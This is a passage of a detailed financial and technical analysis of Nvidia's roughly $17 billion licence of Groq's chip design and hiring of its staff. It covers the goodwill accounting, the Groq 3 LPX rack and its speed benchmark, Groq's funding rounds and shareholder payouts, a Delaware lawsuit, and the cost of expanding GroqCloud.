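Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, so $2.5 billion is about seven weeks of that spending. Nvidia could easily have afforded to recreate the technology. It presumably paid almost seven times as much because recreating it would have taken years and might have failed, and because it wanted the people who had already built it.

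Another valuation method could have given a very different split. Accountants often value technology by estimating the royalties that the buyer no longer has to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a fair royalty is 10% of sales, that the technology lasts five years and that money received a year later is worth 10% less. If Nvidia sold $5 billion of Groq-based chips a year, the technology would be worth about $1.9 billion. If it sold $20 billion a year, the technology would be worth $7.6 billion and goodwill would fall from 85% of the price to 55%, even though Nvidia would have paid the same amount for the same rights.

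 (More exactly, the calculation divides the royalties by 1.1 for each year of waiting.)

Accounting rules also increase the share of goodwill. A company that acquires a business can't list its new employees as a separate asset, so their value goes into goodwill. The same applies to chips that the team has yet to design. Almost any deal in which the buyer mainly wanted the staff would therefore produce a large goodwill figure.

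Nvidia calculated the goodwill by subtraction and did not say how much of it was for the workforce and how much was for future development. If 500 people had moved, for example, the goodwill would come to $29 million per person. The total would also include any overpayment and any amount Nvidia paid to weaken a competitor, which critics of the deal suspect it did.

The accounts support a narrower conclusion, that Nvidia paid mainly for the team's future work. Nvidia left Groq's existing products behind, and eight months later it had the Groq 3 LPX in full production.

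### The gap between $20 billion and $17 billion

Reuters reported the $20 billion figure on 24 December 2025, citing CNBC, in a story that IEEE ComSoc lists among its references. Groq gave no price in its announcement. The $16.9 billion in Nvidia's accounts is $3.1 billion lower, but still almost two and a half times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued all of Groq three months earlier.

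Imputed interest explains only about $80 million of the difference, since Nvidia owed about $4 billion with interest and $3.92 billion without it.

Pay for the hired staff could explain much more. If a buyer promises people money or shares on condition that they stay, accountants treat the promise as pay for future work, so it is recorded as an expense over the following years and not as part of the purchase price. Nvidia's employees generally receive their share awards in stages over four years, as long as they remain. A journalist who added up everything Nvidia had promised could therefore reach a higher total than the one in Note 2.

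Nvidia's figures for share awards are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia granted its whole staff awards worth $9.4 billion, up from $7.8 billion the year before. It granted another $9.0 billion or so in the following six months. Awards of $3.1 billion to former Groq employees would be about a third of the total for either of those last two periods, and Nvidia doesn't report them separately. Spread over four years, they would add around $390 million to its expenses every six months. Nvidia's total expense for share awards in the first half of fiscal 2027 was $855 million higher than a year earlier, but growth in its staff and share price could also account for that.

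The $20 billion may also have referred to a different transaction. The Reuters story described Nvidia as buying Groq, but the agreement left the cloud business with its owners. The whole company would cost more than the licence and some of the staff. Or the early figure may have been imprecise.

Neither Nvidia's filings nor Groq's announcement explains the difference. $17 billion is the better figure for what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq, because it comes from audited accounts. The full cost to Nvidia, including pay for the new staff, could be closer to $20 billion.

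### The remaining debt to Groq

Nvidia paid most of the deferred amount in the first half of 2026. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) listed $986 million of "accrued purchase consideration" for the Groq licence, down from $3,921 million in January, after paying $2,944 million. The July balance is $9 million higher than the payments alone would leave, probably because interest had built up on the unpaid part.

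Nvidia recorded this payment under financing, although it had recorded the first $13.0 billion under investing. Under US accounting rules, a payment made long after a purchase generally counts as repaying a debt to the seller, and debt repayments are recorded as financing. The change doesn't mean that Nvidia had bought shares in Groq or lent it money.

| Date | Paid so far | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
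| 25 January 2026 | $13.0 billion | $3.92 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $15.9 billion | $0.99 billion |

Nvidia had described the whole deferred amount as payable within one year, so the last $986 million should fall due by January 2027. Nvidia can easily pay this. On 17 November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, or about $1.3 billion a day.

The same sum is large for Groq, almost three times the August round. But the cloud business may not be able to use it, because Nvidia owes it to Groq, Inc., and shareholders were to collect the remaining cash, according to the Axios report.

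## What has Nvidia built from Groq's design?

Nvidia has built the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs that it sells as an add-on to its GPU racks. In its first outside test, the LPX generated text for a single user about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service. Nvidia has not published what that text cost to produce, and its figures for the largest models are projections.

### The hardware

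Nvidia unveiled the LPX rack in March 2026, less than three months after the licence deal. Chips usually take years to design, so Groq's engineers had presumably done most of the work before they moved to Nvidia. Igor Arsovski, once Groq's chief architect and now a vice-president at Nvidia, presented the rack in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

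Nvidia's technical article *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* lists 500 MB of SRAM for each LPU, with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, both about double the figures in Groq's brief for its first-generation chip. A 70 GB model that needed 305 of the old chips would need 140 of the new ones, so its weights fit in one rack. Tom's Hardware gives the delay between chips as 350 nanoseconds, about half the earlier figure.

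The LPX works with the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, for which Nvidia has published matching figures.

| | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs |
| Fast memory per processor | 0.5 GB (SRAM) | 288 GB (HBM) |
| Fast memory per rack | 128 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 40,000 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |

The LPX reads its memory 25 times as fast but has less than a hundredth as much. According to Nvidia's product page, each LPX rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. DDR5 can store a large model but is far too slow to replace SRAM during decode.

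Accounts differ on how many LPUs each tray holds. Nvidia's article describes 32 trays with eight LPUs each, for a total of 256. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* gives 16 per tray, which may be a later arrangement of the same 256 chips. *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026) gives three per tray, which would make only 96 across 32 trays.

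The new chip keeps Groq's compiler-made timetable and the 320-byte blocks of data from the 2020 design. An LPU can send each block to its neighbours as soon as that block is ready, without waiting for the rest of the matrix. The timetable also lets the software predict when each circuit will draw power, so the rack can request current in advance, which reduces voltage dips by 60%, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

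### One request through both racks

A language model has dozens of layers, each with two main parts. Attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, so it has to read the KV cache. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes the result using only the model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are FFNs.

Suppose a programmer's AI assistant sends in 100,000 tokens of code and asks for a correction. In the arrangement Nvidia promotes for large models, the request goes through these steps:

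1. Dynamo, Nvidia's routing software, sends the prompt to the Rubin GPUs. They carry out prefill and keep the KV cache in their HBM.
2. To generate a token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer, reading the cache.
3. The GPUs send the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the LPUs.
4. The LPUs run that layer's FFN, whose weights they hold in SRAM, and send the output back.
5. The two racks repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining layers. The finished token then becomes part of the text, and the loop starts again for the next one.

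The KV cache stays with the GPUs because it can become very large. At Llama 2 70B's rate of 0.33 MB per token, a 100,000-token prompt would need 33 GB for one user, a quarter of the SRAM in an LPX rack. The FFN weights take up the same space however long the conversation gets.

Batching is another reason for the division. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that serving more users together hardly makes attention more efficient, because the GPUs must read a separate cache for each user. Batching helps much more with the FFN weights, which all users share. The benefit is smaller in a mixture of experts, where different tokens need different experts, and fast SRAM is most useful there.

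Little data crosses between the racks, but it has to cross quickly. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and passes 7,168 numbers from one to the next. At two bytes per number, each crossing carries about 14 KB. Each token makes 122 crossings, two per layer, which adds up to 1.7 MB. At 1,000 tokens a second, each layer has only 16 microseconds for its attention, its FFN and both crossings.

Moving data between GPUs and LPUs is also awkward because LPUs follow a fixed schedule and GPUs do not. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia manages the timing by placing a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits, between them. Nvidia also divides users into small groups so the GPUs can compute attention for one group while the LPUs run the FFN for another.

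In its August post on the benchmark, Nvidia described this arrangement and two simpler ones:

| Arrangement | Work for the GPUs | Work for the LPUs | What crosses between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each layer | Prefill and attention | FFNs | Intermediate results, many times per token |
| Divide by phase | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Draft and check | The large model | A small model that predicts tokens ahead | Draft tokens and corrections |

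Dividing the work by phase avoids the constant exchange of data but requires enough SRAM to hold the whole model and every user's cache. The draft-and-check arrangement is speculative decoding with the drafting model and the checking model on separate hardware.

### The 3,400-token test

Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed and quality of AI services, tested the LPX on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. The median speed was 3,382 tokens a second with a 10,000-token prompt and 3,431 with a 100,000-token prompt, so the longer prompt did not slow the system down.

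Nvidia supplied the system and ran it in its own data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one after another, to a private service with no other users. The public services it was compared with may have been serving other customers at the same time. The fastest of them reached 870 tokens a second according to Tom's Hardware, and 882 according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), which identifies it as Cerebras. Nvidia's claim to be "4x faster" comes from this comparison.

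In June, Cerebras (2026) published a higher speed on the same model, 1,851 tokens a second, also measured by Artificial Analysis, but didn't give the prompt length. Longer prompts or heavier traffic could explain the drop by August. If the June test used a prompt of about 10,000 tokens, the LPX is only 1.8 times as fast at that length. A fair comparison would test both companies' systems on private machines with the same prompts.

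Most other services are much slower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, which compares public providers of the model, lists SambaNova as the fastest at 488 tokens a second and the third-fastest provider at 139. The LPX is therefore very fast by any of these comparisons, though its exact lead over Cerebras is uncertain.

The test probably did not involve the layer-by-layer exchange with GPUs. At one byte each, Gemma's weights take up 31 GB, which would fill about 62 LPUs and leave room in the rack for one user's cache. Nvidia explains the result in terms of SRAM and links within the LPX rack, which suggests that the LPUs did all of the decoding. The result is good evidence of the LPUs' own performance but little evidence of how well they work with Rubin GPUs.

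At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. Reading the weights would take less than one microsecond of that if all 256 chips read their shares simultaneously at full bandwidth. Most of the time must be spent on something else, probably sending results between chips and waiting for them to arrive. More memory bandwidth would therefore do little to speed up a model of this size, but shorter delays between chips could still help.

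Nvidia's own figures are higher. It measured a median of 4,767 tokens a second on a set of coding questions and demonstrated 10,996 at Hot Chips, where Arsovski told the audience that the second figure was "self-reported".

### Why agents gain most from fast decode

People read about four words a second, so someone who reads a chatbot's answer as it appears gains little from thousands of tokens a second. Jobs such as summarising a million documents don't need that speed either, because a data centre can work on many documents at once.

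An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task, often has to work in sequence. For example, it writes some code, runs it, reads the error and only then tries again. Faster decode shortens this process, while adding more chips to serve more users does not. Nvidia calculates that generating 5,000 tokens takes about 1.5 seconds at the LPX's speed and 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second. It estimates that today's popular agent tools run at about 60 tokens a second, at which the same output would take 83 seconds.

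Agents also have long contexts, because each step adds to the text the model must take into account at the next, so the 100,000-token test is more relevant to them than a test with a short prompt.

The saving for a whole task is smaller than these speeds suggest, because agents also wait for prefill and for their tools. The time for a task is roughly

number of steps × (tokens per step ÷ decode speed + other time per step)

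Take an invented task with 100 steps, each with 1,000 tokens of output and five seconds of other time:

| Decode speed | Time writing | Other time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens/s | 27.8 min | 8.3 min | 36.1 min |
| 870 tokens/s | 1.9 min | 8.3 min | 10.2 min |
| 3,431 tokens/s | 0.5 min | 8.3 min | 8.8 min |

Decode is 57 times faster in the last row than in the first, but the whole task finishes only about four times faster. Going from 870 to 3,431 tokens a second saves less than a minute and a half. An agent that generates much more text at each step, as reasoning models often do, would gain more. In its launch release, Nvidia (2026) promised coding tasks "in minutes versus hours", which is possible only if decode takes up nearly all of the task's time.

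### What speed for one user leaves out

A cloud company earns money from all the tokens its equipment generates, so total output matters as well as the speed each user gets. Nvidia's own charts at Hot Chips showed that moving more of the work to LPUs raised the speed for each user by up to five times but made the whole system less efficient, ServeTheHome reported. GPUs alone were still best for customers who could wait.

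Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB200 NVL72, an older Nvidia rack. That comparison is at 400 tokens a second per user, a speed that GPUs can reach only by serving few people at once. Nvidia's revenue estimates give a better idea of what the LPUs add. It projects up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt for Vera Rubin alone and up to ten times with LPX, so adding the LPUs would roughly double revenue per megawatt.

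Even that depends on customers paying high prices. Nvidia's estimates include tiers at $45 and $150 per million tokens for a model with two trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* lists an average price of $0.39 for a 120-billion-parameter model at about 1,700 tokens a second. Nvidia's prices are more than a hundred times higher, though its model is far larger, so the two aren't directly comparable. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* argues that some buyers will pay $100 or more for code generation. Without the rack's price and a measured total throughput, nobody outside Nvidia can calculate how much of that would be profit.

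The largest models are also harder for the hardware to run. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would fill more than 1,300 LPUs, or six racks, and a two-trillion-parameter model would need about 4,000 LPUs, or 16 racks. Leaving the attention weights on the GPUs would reduce these numbers a little. Nvidia's links can connect LPUs across racks, but its published result for a two-trillion-parameter model is a projection based on a scaled-up version of a smaller model.

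In May 2025, Cerebras announced that an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, had recorded 2,522 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on its hardware, against 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, nearly 13 times as many as Gemma, so it takes much more memory to store. But it uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so it requires less reading from memory per token than Gemma does.

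Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* argues that the bigger test will be commercial use, where cost, the range of models and the share of time the racks are busy all matter.

### The first buyers

Nvidia named the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt LPX, and wrote that Groq "plans to be among the platform's earliest adopters". Nvidia's launch-day blog also mentioned CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, but CoreWeave was adopting Nvidia's network equipment and SpaceXAI was adopting Nvidia's Vera processors.

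Groq had already said in June that LPX would provide some of its new capacity, as Deutscher reported. Groq is therefore set to buy a product based on its own design from Nvidia, which licensed that design. The product also carries Groq's name, because Nvidia licenses the names "Groq" and "LPU" from Groq, Inc. The payments in Nvidia's annual report are fixed sums, so Groq apparently earns nothing extra when Nvidia sells a rack to Nebius or anyone else.

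Nvidia is probably selling the chips to Groq, not buying them from it as ServeTheHome described. Nvidia's annual report states that the deal excludes Groq's existing products, and Groq describes itself as an adopter of the new racks.

Groq's advantage over Nebius is experience. Groq calls itself the only team that has run LPUs "in production at scale", though it gained that experience on an older chip and with some people who now work for Nvidia. Nebius can offer the same hardware to developers through the service they already use.

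Neither Groq nor Nebius had announced a delivery by late August. Nebius planned to bring LPX to its service, and Groq wrote of its capacity as still to come online. "Full production" refers to Nvidia's manufacturing and doesn't mean that customers have working racks. It is unclear whether either company has received any since then.

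## Did Groq lose half its value?

Groq's valuation halved between September 2025 and August 2026, but its shareholders didn't lose half their money. In between, Groq licensed its chip design to Nvidia for about $17 billion, lost most of its staff and arranged to pay much of the money to its shareholders. The August investors were valuing the cloud business that remained.

### Four funding rounds in two years

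| Round | Money raised | Value including the new money | Value before it | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $640 million | $2.8 billion | $2.16 billion | 23% |
| September 2025 | $750 million | $6.9 billion | $6.15 billion | 11% |
| June 2026 | $650 million | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| August 2026 | $350 million | $3.5 billion | $3.15 billion | 10% |

The first row assumes that the $2.8 billion includes the new money, as the later figures do.

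A post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including those just sold. If a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million more at $35 each, it raises $350 million, the buyers own 10%, and the post-money valuation is $3.5 billion. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $3.15 billion.

Groq's August release didn't specify whether the $3.5 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. EconoTimes' *Groq Executive Chairman Pitches $8 Billion Pre-Money Series B Valuation* (2026) calls it post-money and cites a Bloomberg report of a $3.15 billion valuation before the round, which adds up to $3.5 billion with the $350 million raised. If $3.5 billion had been the pre-money figure, the investors would have bought 9.1% of the company instead of 10%.

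Both kinds of valuation can overstate what a company is worth. Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as getting their money back before other owners if the company is sold. Multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares treats employees' ordinary shares as equally valuable.

The September 2025 round was the last before the Nvidia deal. Disruptive led the round, and the other large investors included BlackRock, Neuberger Berman and Deutsche Telekom Capital Partners (Groq, 2025). By then, Disruptive had invested nearly $350 million in Groq.

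### The June 2026 round

Groq raised $650 million in June, mostly from investors it had just paid. *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that existing backers reinvested alongside Disruptive and Infinitum, which had guaranteed the round. The round was less than 4% of the $17 billion from Nvidia, so the owners could easily have financed it from their payouts.

eWeek's *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal* noted that Groq didn't disclose its valuation in the June round. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资估值35亿美元 Nvidia也参与投资* (2026) reported that the round had "reset" the valuation, but gave no figure. If Groq's share price didn't fall between June and August, the June valuation was at most $3.15 billion including the $650 million raised, or $2.5 billion excluding it.

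The June money also makes the August valuation look better, because the $3.5 billion includes the full $1 billion Groq raised in the two rounds. Investors therefore valued the rest of the company at about $2.5 billion, assuming it still held the cash or had spent it on things worth what they cost.

### What happened to the $17 billion

Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which relied on people close to the deal, gives the most detailed account of the payouts. Most shareholders would receive per-share payments based on a $20 billion valuation of Groq. About 85% would come up front, another 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. Nvidia's payments to Groq were slightly slower, with about 77% at closing.

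Employees of start-ups usually earn their shares in stages, or "vest" them, over about four years. The treatment of staff depended on whether they had already earned their shares and whether they were leaving for Nvidia:

| Group | Vested shares | Unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most staff who joined Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock, released in stages |
| About 50 of those who joined Nvidia | Cash | Cash |
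| Staff who stayed at Groq | Cash | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |

New employees normally have to wait a year before any of their shares vest. Groq waived that wait for everyone who had joined within the past year, so that they could be paid too. Groq had never before arranged for staff or investors to sell their shares, according to Axios.

Axios reported that about 90% of employees were moving to Nvidia. The Korean news site iNews24's *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (2026) put the number at 150 to 200 engineers. The two figures may not conflict, because the Korean one counts only engineers.

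金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, describes a lawsuit by two shareholders. According to the court papers, $17 billion was for all shareholders and $3 billion was restricted Nvidia stock for the employees who moved. This supports the view that pay for the hired staff explains the gap between the press figure and the one in Nvidia's accounts.

### What a 1% holder received

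In September 2025, a 1% stake in Groq, Inc. was worth $69 million on paper. If Groq distributed the whole $17 billion from Nvidia equally across all shares, the stake's holder would receive $170 million, almost two and a half times as much. On Nvidia's payment schedule, about $130 million of this would have been available at closing and another $29 million by July 2026, with roughly $10 million still to come.

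The real payout could be smaller, and the largest possible deduction is tax. The lawsuit describes the $17 billion as taxable income for Groq. In a share sale, the sellers pay tax on their gains, but the company doesn't pay tax on the price. Under a licence, the company can owe tax on the payment, and its shareholders can owe more when they receive what is left. At the federal rate of 21%, tax on the full amount would be about $3.6 billion, though Groq could presumably reduce this with losses from earlier years.

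Preferred shareholders' rights could also reduce what ordinary shareholders get. Groq had raised about $3.3 billion from investors since 2016, according to Axios. Under the most common terms, preferred shareholders can either take back their original investment or share the proceeds like everyone else. With this much money available, they would do better by sharing, so ordinary shareholders would lose nothing. Under less common terms, preferred shareholders can do both, taking the $3.3 billion first and then a share of the remainder.

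| Assumption | Payout to an ordinary holder of 1% |
|---|---|
| Groq distributes all $17 billion equally | $170 million |
| Groq first pays 21% tax on all of it | $134 million |
| Groq pays that tax and preferred holders recover $3.3 billion first | $101 million |

Even the last figure is well above $69 million. The holder would receive less than the September value only if tax, fees, prior claims and any cash that Groq kept took more than 59% of the $17 billion. These calculations leave out the holder's own taxes and assume that Groq issued no further shares before the deal.

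These figures also depend on which shares the 1% is measured against. A post-money valuation normally counts unvested staff shares, but staff who joined Nvidia mostly exchanged theirs for Nvidia stock. If that $3 billion of stock replaced 15% of all Groq's shares, the owners of the other 85% shared the $17 billion. A 1% stake in the full count would then pay $200 million before deductions, which matches the $20 billion valuation in the Axios report. The report and the lawsuit are harder to reconcile on tax. If Groq had a large tax bill, it would have needed other money to pay everyone at the full $20 billion price.

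### The shareholders who sued

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, the two shareholders, are former Groq engineers who left before the Nvidia deal. According to iNews24, they filed their complaint on 2 October 2026 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* identifies the defendants as Groq's directors and a former officer. The plaintiffs allege that the directors did not hold a shareholder vote or run a process to get the best price.

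The former Groq engineers suing the board argue that Groq should have received more from Nvidia, which could be true even if every shareholder made a large profit. According to 金融界, they claim that some shareholders had to cash out at a price that did not reflect the technology's future growth or its extra value to Nvidia, while managers gained heavily. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, wrote that they accuse the board of having "kept billions from other shareholders".

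The $3 billion in Nvidia stock is central to that allegation. If it only replaced unvested Groq shares at the price everyone else received, as Axios described, the other owners lost nothing from it. But if part of it was a bonus for moving to Nvidia, Nvidia might otherwise have paid that part to Groq, and all shareholders would have shared it.

The complaint about the vote depends partly on how the court classifies the deal. Delaware law generally requires shareholders to approve a merger or a sale of substantially all of a company's assets. Groq can argue that it granted a non-exclusive licence and kept its technology and its cloud, though the plaintiffs can respond that the technology was worth much less to Groq without the engineers who understood it. iNews24 reported that Groq has called the suit baseless and said the deal gave substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees.

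### Why a ten-year-old company raised a Series A

Start-ups label their rounds with letters because each round usually creates a new class of preferred shares. Groq had already reached Series D in August 2024. Calling the August 2026 round a Series A suggests that its investors bought into a new entity, Groq LLC, rather than Groq, Inc., which made the deal with Nvidia.

Groq, Inc. still existed after the deal. In May 2026 it settled its trademark suit against Groq Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groq AI Hardware Firm Settles Trademark Suit Against Groq Health* (2026). It also announced the $650 million June round. But in its August release, Groq LLC counts that money towards the $1 billion of "recent funding in the company", as if the two were one business. Paul Hastings, which advised on both rounds and on the Nvidia licence, calls its client "Groq" each time.

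The most likely explanation is that Groq, Inc. collects and distributes the Nvidia money while Groq LLC owns the cloud business, but neither company has confirmed this. If Groq LLC is a subsidiary, the old shareholders may still own part of the cloud business through Groq, Inc. If Groq LLC is a separate company, they would have had to invest again or get a stake another way to own part of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether "Groq 2.0" is a separate company. The May report that shareholders could invest in it after collecting their cash suggests that it may be. So does the special package for staff who stayed, which would have been less necessary if their old shares had carried over. But 金融界 reported that Rubin and Serebrin still hold Groq shares, and iNews24 relayed their complaint that existing shareholders were left with a "shell". Law360, however, calls Rubin and Serebrin former stockholders.

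A retained stake would only slightly improve the 1% holder's result. If the old owners kept the whole business until June and the new investors paid the same price per share in both rounds, the old shares would be worth $2.5 billion of the $3.5 billion. One percent of them would be worth $25 million, on top of the cash. If the old shares gave no claim on the cloud business, they would add nothing to the cash.

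### Groq's reply to the headlines

Most reports of the August round led with the fall in Groq's valuation, which was 49%. Dina called $3.5 billion "roughly half" of the September valuation, and so did *Groq Valued at $3.5 Billion in Funding Round After Nvidia Deal*, the opening of a Bloomberg story copied by the venture firm Eniac.

According to 中财网's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026), Groq said the figure reflected its new position after the licence deal and the loss of its founder, not a fall in valuation. 中财网 named no spokesperson and gave no direct quotation, and the statement doesn't appear in Groq's August release, so the original wording is uncertain. Four hours earlier, the same site had described the valuation as nearly cut in half, without including a reply from Groq.

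Groq has an interest in playing down a lower price, and its reported reply doesn't dispute either number. Groq is right that the two prices are for different businesses. The payout is a stronger argument, because a company that pays most of its wealth out to its owners should be worth less afterwards. Listed shares fall for the same reason when a company pays a large special dividend, and investors count the dividend as part of their return.

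The cloud business itself may not have lost value. In September 2025 investors valued Groq at $6.15 billion before their new money, including the chip design, the engineers and the cloud. In August 2026 investors valued what was left at about $2.5 billion. The cloud therefore lost value only if it had accounted for more than about 40% of the earlier valuation. Groq never published a breakdown, but the September investors may well have been paying mainly for the chip, since Nvidia paid $17 billion for the design and the team, without the cloud, three months after that round.

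By November, Alex Davis, Groq's executive chairman, had talked to investors about a Series B at a valuation of $8 billion before the new money, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by EconoTimes. EconoTimes calculated that this was about 2.5 times the August pre-money valuation. An August investor's stake would be worth closer to 2.3 times what they paid, because they bought at $3.5 billion including the new money. Davis was proposing the higher valuation while shares in CoreWeave and Nebius were falling because investors worried about borrowing to build data centres.

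## Can Groq's inference cloud pay for its expansion?

Groq's cloud earns far too little to pay for the expansion. It brought in more than $40 million in 2025 and cost more than $64 million to run, while the chips for the planned capacity could cost over $5 billion. Most of that money would have to come from lenders, landlords, customers or suppliers, and they will want long-term contracts, which Groq has not yet announced.

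### Tokens and clusters

Groq's older cloud product is an interface for developers. A developer's program sends a prompt over the internet, Groq runs it through a model and returns the answer, and the developer pays by the token. Groq hosts open-weight models that it didn't train. Their makers publish the parameters for others to run.

Groq's *Supported Models* gave these prices in August 2026 for the main text models that any developer could use:

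| Model | Speed (tokens/s) | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 1,000 | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 500 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-27B (preview) | 500 | $0.60 | $3.00 |

Input tokens are the prompt and output tokens are the answer. At list price, a request to gpt-oss-120b with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer costs less than a fifth of a cent. Groq's *Changelog* describes a 50% discount on any part of a prompt that the system has recently processed. Groq's *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service*, a price list from 2025, offered the same discount on jobs that could wait at least a day.

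Groq's newer product is dedicated machines. In November 2026, its home page listed three versions, without prices. GroqMetal is "bare-metal infrastructure", meaning customers get the machines to themselves and run their own software. GroqCore adds Groq's inference software, and GroqAssured adds the audit records and access controls that large companies want.

The two products differ in who bears the risk of low demand. If developers send fewer prompts, Groq's revenue falls but its costs hardly change. A customer who rents a cluster for three years normally pays for it even when the machines are idle.

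### What becomes of the old LPUs

Groq has not announced a retirement date for its first-generation LPUs. They presumably still run most of GroqCloud, because the Groq 3 LPX was apparently still unreleased in November, when Groq's home page introduced it with the words "When released".

Developers have fewer models to choose from on GroqCloud than they did a year ago. Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists seven that Groq withdrew between March and August 2026, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Companies that had committed to a minimum spend could keep using four of the seven. Groq added two models in April for enterprise customers only. By 10 November, LLM Reference's *GroqCloud Models* listed nine models on the service, two of which are small filters that detect malicious prompts.

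The LPU's small memory is probably part of the reason Groq withdrew Kimi K2. Each model needs its own set of chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's trillion parameters would fill about 4,300 first-generation LPUs, while gpt-oss-120b would need about 510. Withdrawing Kimi K2 would therefore have freed enough chips for eight copies of the smaller model. Groq's own explanation was that gpt-oss-120b reasons well and runs faster.

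Keeping the old chips running is cheap. At the 185 watts listed in Groq's product brief, an LPU uses about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a year, or $130 of electricity at an assumed 8 cents each. Groq has already paid for the chip, so it is worth keeping as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and upkeep cost. But once a site has no spare power, the old LPUs use electricity that Groq could give to newer machines that might earn more.

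Sites designed for Groq's old racks would probably also need new cooling equipment before the racks could be replaced. Groq advertised those racks as having "no exotic cooling or power requirements", but the LPX is liquid-cooled, as Deutscher noted.

### The cost of 146 more megawatts

Groq made its target slightly firmer over the summer. In June, it expected to "scale toward 200 MW by the end of 2027", and in August it expected to go from 54 megawatts to "200+" in 2027. That is an increase of at least 146 megawatts, and the $1 billion raised since June comes to about $6.8 million per added megawatt.

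Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* values the company's opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion of computing equipment through 2030, for 12 gigawatts that could grow to 16. That puts the price of the chips at roughly $37.5 million per megawatt if the money covers all 16 gigawatts, or $50 million if it covers only 12.

A building with its power supply and cooling costs much less than the chips inside it. The table uses an assumed round number of $10 million per megawatt.

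| | Per megawatt | For 146 megawatts | Share that $1 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling (assumed) | $10 million | $1.5 billion | 68% |
| Nvidia equipment, if $600 billion buys 16 GW | $37.5 million | $5.5 billion | 18% |
| Nvidia equipment, if $600 billion buys 12 GW | $50 million | $7.3 billion | 14% |

At the lower equipment price, $1 billion would fill about 27 megawatts if Groq spent all of it on equipment and somebody else paid for the buildings. Nvidia's estimate includes systems it will sell as late as 2030, so equipment bought in 2027 could cost less. But even at half the lower price, Groq would need $2.7 billion for chips alone.

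Groq may also need more equipment to use all of its existing 54 megawatts. That power could run about 290,000 first-generation LPUs at 185 watts each, before allowing for servers and cooling. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Groq's Saudi project at just over 19,000 LPUs, which would draw about 3.5 megawatts. Groq hasn't published its total chip count, but it wrote in June of fitting out its "existing footprint", which suggests that some of the space was still empty. Filling this space would be quicker than finding new sites, but it wouldn't add to the 54 megawatts if Groq already includes the space in that figure.

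New data centres take a long time to build. On 23 November 2026 Galaxy Digital, which owns a data-centre campus in Texas, registered a single $1.3 billion building there, according to Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026). It is due in June 2028, 19 months after registration. A smaller building could be quicker, but Groq will need sites that already exist or are well under way to reach 200 megawatts in 2027.

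In November, Groq still listed a total of 13 data centres on its home page but named only 11. Canada is the most visible source of growth. Sacra reports that Bell Canada chose Groq as the exclusive inference provider for a planned network of up to 500 megawatts. A 7-megawatt site in Kamloops was already running, and Bell planned 7 megawatts in Merritt and 26 at Thompson Rivers University. If Groq equipped both planned sites and hadn't already counted them, they would supply 33 of the 146 megawatts.

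### Who could pay for the rest

At the lower equipment price, Groq is about $4.5 billion short, even if it rents all its buildings. Neoclouds have several ways to fill such a gap.

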